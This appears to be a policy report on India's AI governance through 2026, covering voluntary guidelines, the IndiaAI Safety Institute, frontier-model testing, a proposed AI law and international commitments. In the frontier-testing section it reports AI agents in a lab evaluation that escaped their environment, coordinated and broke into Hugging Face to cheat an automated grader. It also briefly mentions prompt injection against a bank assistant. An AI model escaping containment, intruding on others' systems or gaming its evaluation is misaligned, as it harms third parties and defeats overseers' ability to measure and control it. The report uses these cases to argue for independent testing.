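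CERT-In came nearest to producing a risk framework in November 2026, when it issued guidelines for AI security audits with four tiers of risk. Small firms and start-ups are not exempt if their systems are high-risk or critical. According to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026), the document does not specify its legal basis, when it applies or what happens to organisations that ignore it. A security audit that checks whether outsiders can break into a system would not normally reveal whether a hiring tool discriminates.

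Several bodies have worked on incident reporting. The government's telecom standards body drafted a common format for incidents in telecom networks and critical digital infrastructure. CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, proposed a national framework with an authority to run the database. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes government plans for reporting in telecoms, power and energy. In January 2026, a white paper from the Principal Scientific Adviser again proposed a national database, according to *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). A month later, the government's summary of the Guidelines still listed the database as a recommendation. Much of the technical groundwork exists, but there seems to be no decision yet on who will run the system.

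Progress on the last two steps is harder to judge. AZB & Partners' tracker lists no circular, but it also omits the governance group, which certainly exists, so this is weak evidence that no circular was issued. The officials who spoke to Aryan described sandboxes as part of a future legal framework. The committee had also suggested that MeitY might publish a schedule for compliance with the voluntary measures within 9 to 12 months. That period ended in November 2026, and it is not clear whether the ministry published one.

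### Can voluntary measures work?

The main criticism is that the Guidelines lack legal force. Duggal wants a dedicated law covering liability, accountability and transparency. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the research firm Digital Futures Lab, told Krishnan that the committee did not explain how India would reach its goals and had overlooked job losses, psychological and environmental harm, and market concentration.

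Aneja is right about job losses, which the committee mentioned only as a subject for research. MeitY has since assigned that subject to the governance group. The rest of the criticism is overstated. The committee lists market concentration among its systemic risks, discusses harm to children's mental development and asks developers to use resources responsibly, although it covers each only briefly.

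The committee goes further in defending self-regulation than its co-author Amlan Mohanty does. It argues that existing laws still bind everyone, that voluntary measures can change quickly as risks change, and that experience with them will provide evidence for binding rules. It also expects pressure from competitors, civil society, auditors and parliamentary hearings. Yash Shah, who heads a software company, told Krishnan that a financial start-up in Bengaluru can launch an AI lending model faster than it could under the European Union's rules.

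The committee's incentives could persuade a start-up to adopt safeguards, since a young company may badly want a government certificate, a free toolkit or an investor. The same incentives mean little to OpenAI or Google, which have plenty of money and already have many users in India. The voluntary system is therefore likely to have the least influence on the companies whose models pose the greatest risks.

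The plan to learn from voluntary measures has a similar weakness. Careful companies are more likely to report their failures, so the government could have good information about those companies and very little about careless ones. It might then conclude that binding rules were unnecessary. India could avoid this by requiring companies to report serious incidents while keeping the committee's promise of confidentiality and no penalties. Companies would not need permission to release a model, and officials would learn about near misses they might otherwise never hear of.

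## What can the IndiaAI Safety Institute test?

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is best placed to test AI products that people in India already use, for faults such as bias or poor handling of Indian languages. It could also examine models that anyone can download. Testing an unreleased frontier model for dangerous abilities is much harder, because this requires the developer's cooperation and a team of specialists, and there is little sign that the institute has either. It is unclear whether the institute has evaluated any frontier model, before or after release.

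### A hub without a clear staff

An Indian AI safety institute was under discussion by 2024. *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024), an essay for the think tank Carnegie India written after talks with people in industry and government, sketched what one might look like. In December the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, that it had consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies on the institute's scope and way of working. Vaishnaw announced the institute at the end of January 2025, at the event where the first 18,000 GPUs were also announced, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025).

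The institute uses a hub-and-spoke model, with a central office assigning work to partner institutions. On 9 May 2025 IndiaAI, the government unit that runs the IndiaAI Mission, invited universities, research bodies, companies, start-ups and public agencies to apply to become partners. It later extended the deadline by a month, to 9 July. Each partner must set up its own "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" and do the work the hub assigns, with grant funding. It is unclear which partners IndiaAI chose.

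This form suits a country whose AI researchers work on many campuses. The hub can use a speech laboratory in one city and a security group in another without hiring either. The form suits frontier testing less well, because a developer that guards an unreleased model is unlikely to share it with a dozen universities. It could also create conflicts of interest. IIT Bombay, for example, leads BharatGen, one of the developers the Mission funds. If IIT Bombay also hosted a cell, the hub would have to send BharatGen's models elsewhere for testing. The hub has a similar conflict, since its parent pays for the Indian models that the hub might have to criticise.

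On 31 March 2026, the government ordered the transfer of Abhishek Singh, chief executive of the institute's parent organisation, the IndiaAI Mission, before it had named a successor, according to *Abhishek Singh of IndiaAI Mission named director general of National Testing Agency* (2026). By June it had appointed Saurabh Vijay as chief executive and Sudeep Shrivastava as chief operating officer, according to Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission appoints Saurabh Vijay as CEO, Sudeep as COO*.

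Two job notices from that year show how much of the institute remained to be built. IndiaAI's *Director* (2026), which closed on 2 June, sought a contract head for the institute. The director's duties include finalising the scope of work, getting the hub-and-spoke model running, recruiting a team and overseeing model evaluations. It is unclear whether IndiaAI filled the post. In September, IndiaAI's *General Manager* (2026) sought someone to run the whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar and support the institute's "establishment and build-out", including its design and technical capabilities.

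The institute's budget and headcount are unclear too. The nearest figure to a budget is the ₹20.46 crore the Mission set aside for the pillar over five years, and that money also has to pay for university research.

Under the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the institute is to draft standards, develop the metrics and test methods needed to apply them, and assess risks for the new governance bodies. It should also forecast AI's effects on jobs, privacy and competition, provide training courses, issue guidance on how existing laws apply to AI, and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. The *Guidelines* recommend that the government provide "adequate resources" but do not suggest a sum. They list the institute among advisory bodies, so a company can legally refuse a test.

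### Thirteen projects

The clearest output so far is a set of 13 research projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. The Mission chose the first eight, all at universities, in October 2024, before the institute existed. According to NDTV, those eight cover bias mitigation, machine unlearning and synthetic data.

A second call opened on 10 December 2024 and drew more than 400 proposals. Ten months later, the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced that five had succeeded. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to advance safe and trusted AI in country* describes their subjects:

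- a deepfake detection and governance system, led by IIT Jodhpur with IIT Madras
- AI Vishleshak, a tool from IIT Mandi and the Himachal Pradesh forensic service that detects altered audio and video and forged signatures
- real-time detection of deepfake voices
- an evaluation of gender bias in language models used in farming
- penetration-testing tools for language models and other generative AI

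A foreign laboratory would probably not do work like the study of farming models. A model might assume that a woman who asks about a crop loan is asking on her husband's behalf, and an evaluator would need to know something about Indian land ownership to notice the mistake.

The penetration-testing project comes closest to frontier safety. A penetration test is an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses. A tool of this kind might check whether hidden instructions on a web page can make a bank's AI assistant reveal account details, which measures how easily someone can attack the AI system. To assess severe risks, a tester also needs to know how well the model could attack other systems, and none of the 13 projects appears to measure that.

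The programme seems not to have grown for a year. After the first eight projects and the five announced later, Shrivastava still gave the total as 13 on 7 October 2026, exactly a year after the second announcement. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported that the Mission meant to add projects after the institute was formally constituted, so the institute had still not been formally constituted 20 months after Vaishnaw's announcement.

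At the same event Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method, which lets people compare models. Vatsa's university works on at least two of the Mission's projects, so the criticism came from close to the programme. Taken literally, his claim is too strong, because Indian researchers have published datasets for measuring caste and religious bias in language models, such as IndiBias in 2024. It is better supported as a claim about use, since the leading developers do not rely on Indian benchmarks when they decide whether a model is safe to release.

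### How a government tests a frontier model

A government needs five things to find out whether a new model could help criminals break into a bank's payment system. India can supply more of them for a model that is already available than for one still inside an American laboratory.

| Requirement | Model already released | Unreleased frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes, through the public product or a download | Only if the developer agrees |
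| Secure computing | Partly: India has the chips but would need isolation and monitoring | Partly: the developer would probably host the model |
| Specialists | Partly in cybersecurity, with little sign of a biology team | The same |
| Test design | Yes for language, bias and safeguards | Partly |
| A channel to people who can act | Yes for banks and other regulated users | No clear power to delay a release |

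Access is the hardest to obtain. A tester who uses the public chatbot meets all its safeguards, so a refusal shows only that one request failed. To measure what the model can do, the tester needs a version that does not refuse, permission to run thousands of attempts, and preferably a record of the model's written reasoning. An access agreement sets these terms, along with how long before release the test starts, who sees the results and how much the government may publish. No Indian law requires developers to sign such an agreement. With an open model, the institute could download the files and try to remove the safeguards itself.

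The test then needs a secure place to run. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, describe a recent evaluation at a leading laboratory in which AI agents escaped while working on nearly 900 security puzzles. The roughly 1,200 agents sent one another over 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined in a break-in at Hugging Face, lasting about five days, to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could cheat it. Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. The safeguards were off, as they have to be in a test of raw ability, and there was no other monitoring to catch the agents. The laboratory needed about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to fully understand what had happened. A university cell with a few ordinary servers would be at least as exposed.

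Computing power is a smaller obstacle. An open model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 chips, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. Renting those 16 chips for 30 days at the Mission's subsidised price of ₹92 per chip per hour would cost about ₹1.06 million, or roughly 0.5 per cent of the pillar's five-year allocation, and the Mission has idle chips. Containment is missing. DEPA's clean rooms, for example, are meant to keep outsiders away from hospital records, which is a different problem from keeping a capable agent in.

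Qualified people are probably scarcer than chips. The bank test needs security professionals who know payment software, and engineers who can build the tools that let the model perform at its best. Otherwise, a weak result may mean only that the testers used the model badly. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons requires biologists who can judge if an answer would save an attacker significant time, and strict rules to stop dangerous answers from leaking. India has many people with the right scientific training, but there is little sign that the institute has assembled them.

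Some of the government's hiring for this work is outside the institute. In August 2026 the National e-Governance Division (NeGD), which helps build digital public services, advertised for a single researcher. The job, described in NeGD's *AI Safety Researcher* (2026), is to attack models used for tasks such as fraud scoring and face recognition before the government puts them into service, for example by corrupting the training data or working out whether a particular person's record was in it. This testing should make public services safer, but these are mostly small, specialised models, and attacking them is poor preparation for measuring what a frontier agent can do.

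A test needs a narrower question than "Is this model dangerous?", such as whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in a copy of a bank's payment software within 24 hours without human help. The testers also need to compare results, for example between two equally skilled teams, only one of which can use the model. If both teams do equally well, the model has added little to the danger.

The number of attempts matters as well. If a model fails every one of n independent attempts, its true success rate p could still be above zero. The highest value that fits the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, comes from

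(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, which is enough for a criminal who can automate thousands of attempts. To bring the limit down to 1% in each of the 22 languages that the Constitution lists, the institute would need about 300 failed attempts per language, or 6,600 in all. Software can easily run that many, but someone who reads Santali or Dogri has to check that the scoring is right. India could contribute this language expertise to frontier testing, and Britain and the United States would struggle to match it.

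Finally, the result has to reach someone who can act on it. The developer may fix the fault voluntarily. If not, the institute can brief MeitY's expert committee and the governance group, CERT-In can issue a binding security direction, and the RBI can tell banks how to use the model or to stop using it. None of them has a clear power to make a developer in California delay a launch. The American government has more leverage. Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) reports that Washington imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and that Anthropic suspended access, then restored it to selected American organisations after strengthening its safeguards.

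### Britain, the United States and Singapore

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation cannot compel a developer to submit a model either. Nor can the research centre at Nanyang Technological University that Singapore designated as its safety institute in 2024. The budget and staff figures below date from 2022 to 2025 and may have changed since.

| Country | Budget | Staff | Access to models | Power to require a test |
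|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About £66 million a year (2025) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | Leading models before release, by voluntary agreement | None |
| United States | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024) | A team inside NIST, the federal standards agency | Agreements signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, covering unreleased models | None of its own |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the host centre (2022) | University researchers | Joint tests with other institutes, mainly of released models | None |
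| India | ₹20.46 crore over five years for the whole safety pillar (2024) | Unclear; director's post advertised in 2026 | Public products and open models | None |

Britain's budget of £66 million a year is nearly ₹800 crore at ₹120 to the pound, while India's pillar averages about ₹4 crore a year. Even if the institute received all of the pillar's money, Britain would be spending almost 200 times as much.

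The American example is a reason not to judge a testing body by its formal position alone. The US testing body's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and Arvind Raman was to replace him (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*). Leadership changes therefore also happen outside India, but an established team can keep testing while it waits for a new director.

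Because this access is voluntary, a developer must see some benefit in granting it. Britain can offer a large team of specialists and knowledge from its security services. India would offer its languages and a very large number of users. These are attractive to a company that wants its product to work in India, but they are a weaker reason to hand over an unreleased model for a hacking test.

Singapore is probably the more useful example for India in the short term. Its centre is also based at a university, and the country has focused on methods that companies can apply to their own systems. The Guidelines committee cited two of these, AI Verify and Veritas, which help organisations check fairness and transparency. India could build similar tools for hiring, lending and health without waiting for an agreement with OpenAI. These tools would do little about severe risks, though, because a model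 can pass a fairness test and still be very good at breaking into computers.

### Does India have a working institute?

By autumn 2026, several people were arguing that India's safety institute existed mainly on paper. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (1 October 2026) warned that if India waited, others would define what AI safety means for the developing world.

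The criticism from Ravindran and Joshi carries particular weight because Balaraman Ravindran chaired the committee that wrote the Guidelines and now sits on MeitY's expert committee. On 20 September, he and Joshi praised the governance framework but wrote that India still needs "an operational layer of experts" who would measure, monitor and inspect AI systems independently and full-time. Ravindran and Joshi also want tiered rules on access and mandatory incident reporting. Ten months earlier, Ravindran's committee had only wanted to encourage companies to report incidents.

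The account of the Hugging Face break-in is a good argument for independence from developers. The laboratory had strong reason to find out quickly what its agents were doing, and plenty of talented staff, yet it took about two months to get a full picture. A government that relied on the developer's reports would have known even less. India would still need a way to get its inspectors access, since without it they could study only what a company chooses to release.

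Commentators who disagree about regulation agree on the need for independent testing. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who opposes binding rules for models at this stage, told Business Standard that India's immediate priority should be being able to test AI systems independently. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, who wants a regulator able to delay releases, argued that industry bodies can set common benchmarks but cannot hold their own members to account. Lalitagauri Kulkarni, a columnist for Business Standard, had argued in August that India must be able to decide for itself when a frontier model is safe enough for Indian conditions. Kulkarni was thinking of payments, telecoms and hospitals, where one fault could affect very many people.

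The government says the institute already exists and is working. S. Krishnan wrote in November 2025 that the Mission had "instituted" it, and in March 2026 the government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described it as working with universities, companies and public bodies to build safety and trust. Officials have also said that India has no reason to slow down, because its efforts centre on applications and on models suited to people's needs. In October, Shrivastava cited the restricted Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face as evidence of a dire need for proper regulation and guardrails. A day later, Vaishnaw promised that the coming consultation paper would cover AI safety as well as deepfakes and harm to users, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

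Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what an institute is. If a programme that pays universities to study safety counts, India has had one since 2024, before the institute was announced. But if an institute has to be a permanent team that can test a model and tell a minister or a bank what it found, the government's own job notices support the critics, because they show that the institute is still looking for someone to finalise its scope. An institute at that stage may well have done useful work, but it is unlikely to have run a serious evaluation of a frontier model.

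The focus on applications is reasonable for many present harms. It is less reassuring for a bank whose application runs on a foreign frontier model, because the bank has no practical way to test what that model could do as an agent. The institute could start on that problem without new powers. For example, it could test how often the most widely used chatbots write a convincing bank fraud script when asked in several ways in ten Indian languages, and publish the method and scores. That would require modest computing power, good linguists and security staff, and a director permitted to publish results that a large company might not like.

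## Why did the government turn towards an AI law in 2026?

In December 2025 the Indian government told Parliament that AI did not need its own law, but ten months later the IT minister said it did. Officials have mostly cited the age of the IT Act and harms such as deepfakes, but the timing suggests that the hacking ability of new frontier models mattered at least as much. MeitY has not yet published the consultation paper that would show what kind of law it wants.

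### From "not required" to a "threshold"

Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, set out the government's earlier position in the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025. He said India did not need a "horizontal" AI law, meaning one that covers every industry, at that stage, according to Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based AI Governance Framework*. Existing statutes and sector regulators would govern AI, and the Guidelines added no independent audits, appeal system or oversight body. ANI's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment* (2025) reported that Prasada denied this let companies deploy high-risk systems without restriction.

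Members of Parliament were less satisfied. On 30 March, after a year of hearings with ministries ranging from defence to tourism, the cross-party Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology presented *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The committee asked the government to explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026), and raised concerns about foreign models training on Indian data and about risks to children.

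The first sign of a change inside the government came a month later, when senior officials told Aryan that the new AI Governance and Economic Group would probably push for one legal framework for every company offering AI tools in India, including foreign developers. The officials spoke anonymously, but the plan fitted the group's formal mandate, which included finding gaps in regulation, assessing whether laws needed amending and issuing guidelines to keep companies accountable under Indian law.

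On 11 June, the minister, Vaishnaw, told the Press Trust of India that a new AI law was needed because the technology had changed so much since Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026). Later that month, the government was planning a risk framework and a law, and might introduce a bill before the end of the year, according to Business Standard's Hindi edition (Anshu, 2026).

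S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, was more cautious. On 3 July he said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He declined to give a date, explaining that officials could prepare a draft but could not say when a law would emerge. Six days later he announced that the ministry would consult interested groups and start drafting.

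On 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised that the consultation paper would come out within a month and form the basis for regulation (Aryan 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). Vaishnaw called safety the most important point. The paper would also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and training for workers, according to The New Indian Express. But Vaishnaw said that a law could not regulate AI by itself, and that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility".

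On 23 October the minister, Vaishnaw, went further, saying that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). In the same speech he named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly, and urged leading AI countries to agree on shared principles for evaluating it. EconoTimes noted that he proposed no duties for those sectors and did not explain what had changed the government's mind.

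The promised month ended on 8 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that the paper was delayed and that MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models, amid global concern about AI and encryption. This explanation is plausible, because encryption protects bank payments and private messages, and a paper written mainly about deepfakes would look out of date if new models threatened encryption. But the same reason could justify almost any delay, because models will still be improving next year.

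### What the law might contain

MeitY has not released a draft bill. Most of what is known about its plans comes from press reports in July. The ministry had asked its cyber laws division to look for gaps in the IT Act and was considering a separate statute, according to Anantam IAS's *India’s Emerging AI Law* (2026), a guide for civil service candidates that summarises an Indian Express report. Officials were studying:

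- how much an AI agent may do without human approval
- whether people must consent before someone makes a synthetic version of their face or voice
- who is liable when a model causes harm
- sandboxes for AI uses with a high impact

Liability may be the hardest of these to settle. A social network can usually identify the user who wrote a post, but a chatbot composes its answer from patterns in a huge amount of training material, so the answer's source is hard to trace. The government asked two private legal experts to draft liability frameworks, according to Ease My Prep, another exam guide. Outlook Business' *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it* explains that the government was also reviewing whether AI companies should have safe harbour at all. Removing it would end the argument over whether a chatbot is an intermediary, but a court would still need a rule for dividing blame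 among the developer, the deployer and a user who deliberately provoked the harmful answer.

The law could also set a risk framework for companies launching new AI services in India, according to ओझा (2026) in *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी*. If companies had to meet it before a launch, this would be India's first attempt to control releases since March 2024, when MeitY dropped the permission requirement in its advisory. An act of Parliament would provide the legal authority that the advisory lacked.

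An AI law could also cover training data. On 24 July the Delhi High Court refused ANI's request for an interim order against OpenAI. It found that the Copyright Act's fair dealing exception covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's reports for training, as Nadkarni wrote in an August column. If this preliminary finding stands, news publishers will need new legislation more than developers do.

The form of the law could matter as much as any of these questions. Parliament could pass a short Act that creates powers and leaves the details, such as which models need testing, to rules that MeitY can change quickly. That would suit a fast-moving technology and weaken the case for waiting. Pattanaik (2026) gives the argument against it in *From Guidelines to Law*: a single ministry already writes nearly all of India's AI rules without a vote in Parliament, so it can reverse them as easily as it issues them.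 A reasonable compromise would put the main duties and the regulator's independence in the Act, and only the technical thresholds in rules.

The government had not brought an AI bill to Parliament by early December. In the session from 20 July to 13 August, three members put forward their own bills on children's online safety. Baijayant Panda's would require a parent's authorisation before a child under 13 could open a social media or gaming account. Manish Tewari's would make platforms look for risks to children in the design of their services, and Kartikeya Sharma's would restrict young people's access to social media at night. Nadkarni did not expect Parliament to take up any of them, and it has not passed a private member's bill since 1970.

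A state could act sooner. In April a planning body in Karnataka drafted a bill that would require labels on AI-generated content and create a state digital safety authority. The bill deals with online content and would not cover the testing of frontier models.

### Why the position changed

The reason officials give most directly is that the IT Act is out of date. The uncertainty over chatbots and safe harbour shows that this is a real problem, but it cannot by itself explain why the government changed its mind within a few months, because the Act was already out of date when Prasada defended it in December 2025.

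Vaishnaw discusses deepfakes more than any other harm. On 8 October he called them a "nuisance" that could cause huge problems in society, and said people were finding them harder to recognise. Victims still often have to go to court. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove fabricated material about Nitin Gadkari, another Union minister, and asked why they had no effective way to deal with obvious abuse without a court case. Politicians are frequent targets, which probably helps keep the subject on the government's agenda. But deepfakes were already a serious problem in 2023, and MeitY tightened its rules on them in February 2026 without a new Act. S. Krishnan said in July that existing law had been adequate for the initial concerns about them.

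The cyber capabilities of new models fit the timing better. On 26 April CERT-In warned that advanced AI tools could find software flaws and carry out multi-stage attacks with little human help. It advised organisations to fix critical flaws within 24 hours. The finance minister had already met banks to discuss the risk. Aryan's report on the planned legal framework appeared three days after the warning. In early June the RBI gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of the gaps in their defences against frontier AI. One of its deputy governors said that the RBI and other regulators were discussing "Mythos-class" models, meaning those as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Vaishnaw's interview came less than a week later.

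None of this proves that Mythos caused the change, and no official appears to have said publicly that it did. The parliamentary committee asked for a law before CERT-In's warning, for other reasons. Still, of the likely causes, only Mythos was clearly new in the spring of 2026.

Over the summer, AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In October a senior IndiaAI Mission official cited one of these break-ins as evidence that AI needed proper regulation. The incidents came too late to explain the April plan, but they may help explain why Vaishnaw went from saying in June that a new legal framework might be needed to speaking of a crossed threshold by October.

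Regulation abroad made the change easier to defend. In July S. Krishnan pointed out that the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now restricting access to some frontier models. IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reports that Indian officials had exchanged ideas with the European Union and others but did not plan to copy either the EU's comprehensive Act or America's earlier, lighter approach. Vietnam had also brought a risk-based AI law into force. Because India's competitors and main supplier were regulating too, it was harder to argue that regulation would put India at a disadvantage.

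Commentators have offered their own explanations. Nadkarni suggested in July that the AI law might be part of a long-planned replacement of the IT Act, and in August that the government was testing whether technology-neutral laws could handle AI's particular risks. Pattanaik sees India as one of many developing countries that acquired AI faster than they built a legal framework to govern it. These explanations are sensible, but officials have not confirmed them.

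Concern about hacking may have persuaded the government to act, but Vaishnaw's list of topics for the paper mostly covers present harms. India could end up with a strong deepfake law and little regulation of the frontier models that worried its banks.

### Four options

Srinivas Padmanabhuni wants binding rules for frontier models under an independent regulator. There is a good case for independence, because MeitY both promotes and regulates AI. But a regulator can't sensibly delay a model until it has the expertise to recognise a dangerous one, and the IndiaAI Safety Institute is not yet equipped to make that judgement.

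Chetan Mangalwedhe would for now impose legal duties only on deployers, in fields such as hiring and credit. Pattanaik also favours risk-based rules, partly modelled on the EU's, and insists that they bind the government. The column's main example is a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a state computer system called Samagra Vedika confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Officials accepted the result, and no law required anyone to check it or explain it to her.

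Ravindran and Joshi propose tiered access and mandatory incident reporting. Under tiered access, for example, anyone could use an ordinary chatbot, but only vetted security teams could use a model's strongest hacking abilities. Officials wouldn't have to decide in advance whether each model is safe, but someone would still have to decide which abilities belong in each tier.

The last option is to keep relying on existing law, as Prasada and the Guidelines committee recommended in 2025. The best argument for this is speed, because new statutes take years to have an effect. The RBI did not need a new Act to make banks assess their defences in June. By contrast, Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023, and its main duties begin in May 2027, 45 months later. An AI Act passed in mid-2027 and introduced as slowly would not bind companies until early 2031. The weakness of this option is that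 no existing law requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities.

Two cases show how differently these options would work. In the first, a company in California runs a frontier model on its own servers and offers it to Indians through an app and to a bank in Kochi through a programming interface. In the second, a start-up in Indore downloads a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can copy), trains it further to find flaws in software, and posts the new version online.

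| Option | Foreign model served from abroad | Open-weight model adapted in India |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier rules and an independent regulator | The developer owes tests. India could enforce this against a large company with business there, but hardly against a small one | The start-up owes tests only if the law treats it as a developer. India could enforce this against a registered company |
| Rules for deployers only | The bank owes checks, and the RBI can enforce them. The developer owes them for its own app only if that use is covered | Businesses that use the model in a covered field owe checks. The start-up owes nothing for posting the files |
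| Tiered access and incident reporting | The developer owes vetting and reports, which India would struggle to verify. The bank owes reports | Access limits fail once the files are public. The start-up owes reports |
| Existing law | The bank answers to the RBI. The developer has some duties on data and unlawful content, but none to test for danger | The start-up may be liable for harm, but owes no test |

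### Enforcing a duty on a foreign developer

India has several ways to put pressure on a foreign company. It can fine a local subsidiary, order internet providers to block a service, or ask app stores to remove an app. In July it asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese battery apps after people used them to disable electric rickshaws remotely, according to *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026). The government is also a customer, and it may ask defence and aerospace bodies to choose Indian models over foreign frontier ones, according to *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (Business Standard, 2026).

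These methods work best against companies with a lot to lose. India is one of OpenAI's largest markets, so OpenAI would probably file test reports rather than risk being blocked. A small provider with no office or staff in India has much less reason to comply. S. Krishnan described the same problem with virtual private networks (VPNs), services that hide a user's location and traffic. India has a registration system for VPN companies, but many ignore it and serve Indian customers from other countries. A VPN would also let an Indian user reach a blocked chatbot.

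Even large companies may not respond promptly. In early July MeitY gave WhatsApp three days to justify its new username feature, and asked it not to launch the feature in India until the ministry finished its consultation. Officials feared that fraudsters would use usernames to impersonate people. On 9 July the ministry was still waiting for an answer. The dispute led some to ask whether MeitY was using safe harbour as a pre-launch approval system. A statute could at least set out publicly when the government may delay a product, for how long, and how the company can appeal.

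Delaying a launch in India would be a weak defence against severe risk. As soon as the model came out in the United States, a criminal in another country could use it to attack the Kochi bank, while the bank's own security team waited for permission to use it. A delay makes more sense for a fault that mainly affects users in India, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice in Malayalam.

Information would help the bank more than a delay would. California and the EU already require large developers to publish safety frameworks or evaluate their most capable models. With little extra work for these companies, India could require them to share their test results and to warn CERT-In when a model becomes able to attack a kind of software that Indian banks use. India would still have to trust the developer's account, because it could not inspect the servers in California, but it could punish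 a company that does business in India for hiding a serious incident.

Rules for deployers would be much easier to enforce. The RBI can inspect the Kochi bank, and in June it published draft guidance on model risk that expressly covers AI systems bought from other companies. The bank could test how often the assistant misstates the terms of a loan and refuse to buy a model that fails. But it could not find out whether the same model helps criminals write malware, and the RBI could not stop the developer from selling it to those criminals. When Indians use the developer's own app, no Indian company deploys the model, so even an Act limited to deployers would have to deal with the foreign company.

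Indian law can reach the government more easily than any other deployer. A rule that an official must review any automated decision to cut off someone's food ration would have helped the widow in Hyderabad, and would not need cooperation from companies in California. But the government can exempt its own agencies from the whole DPDP Act, so Pattanaik has good reason to ask that an AI law not allow such exemptions.

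### Enforcing a duty on an adapted model

India has little hope of controlling the original developer of the open-weight model. The Chinese company may have no customers or staff in India, and a fine would not recall files that thousands of people have already copied. India could more easily enforce rules against the Indore start-up, which has directors, a bank account and an address.

Whether the start-up would owe anything under a frontier law depends on how the law defines a developer. A threshold based on training computation would probably miss it. Using the estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, further training of a model with 100 billion parameters on one billion tokens would take

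6 × 100 billion × 1 billion = 6 × 10^20 operations

The start-up's own training amounts to about one part in 17,000 of the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, although the finished model might be much better at hacking than the one the start-up downloaded. The law could count the original training as well, but then every company that slightly adjusted a large open model would count as a frontier developer.

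A better rule would depend on what the change does. A start-up that adapts a model to give crop advice in Marathi should need only ordinary accuracy checks. One that trains a model to break into software, or removes its safeguards, should have to test the result and restrict access to it. Such a rule would also spare most Indian companies that build on open models, which the government wants to encourage, from these stricter requirements.

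Existing law applies mostly after harm has occurred. Hacking is already a crime, and under the Consumer Protection Act a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a defective product. A seller can also be liable if it had substantial control over the product's design or testing. If a start-up adapts an existing model, a court may not be able to tell whether a fault came from the original training or from the start-up's changes. Requiring the start-up to record its changes and test the model before and after making them would give a victim some evidence.

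Limits on access cannot work for files that are already public, but incident reporting still can. If the start-up's agent strayed into another company's server during a test, the start-up would have to report it, even if nobody suffered a loss. Other companies using the same Chinese model could then check their own safeguards. A law would not reach an anonymous programmer who adapts a model at home and never reports anything, so banks and hospitals would still need to defend against such models.

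## What has India supported in international talks on AI safety?

India has endorsed most of the main international statements on AI since 2023, including two in which governments promised to work on severe risks from frontier models. None of these statements is legally binding. The declaration that India negotiated as host of the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 does not contain the word "safety" and names no specific severe risk. But most of the language on severe risks had disappeared a year before, at the Paris summit that India co-chaired.

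### Three meetings in 2023

India set out its approach in September 2023, before the first AI safety summit, while it chaired the G20 group of large economies. In their New Delhi declaration, the G20's leaders promised a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI that would take account of the risks. They listed issues that governments had to address, including human rights, safety, human oversight, bias and privacy.

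Two months later Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where India, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that do not behave as people intend. They said frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including testing, and promised to develop their own evaluation methods and public-sector expertise.

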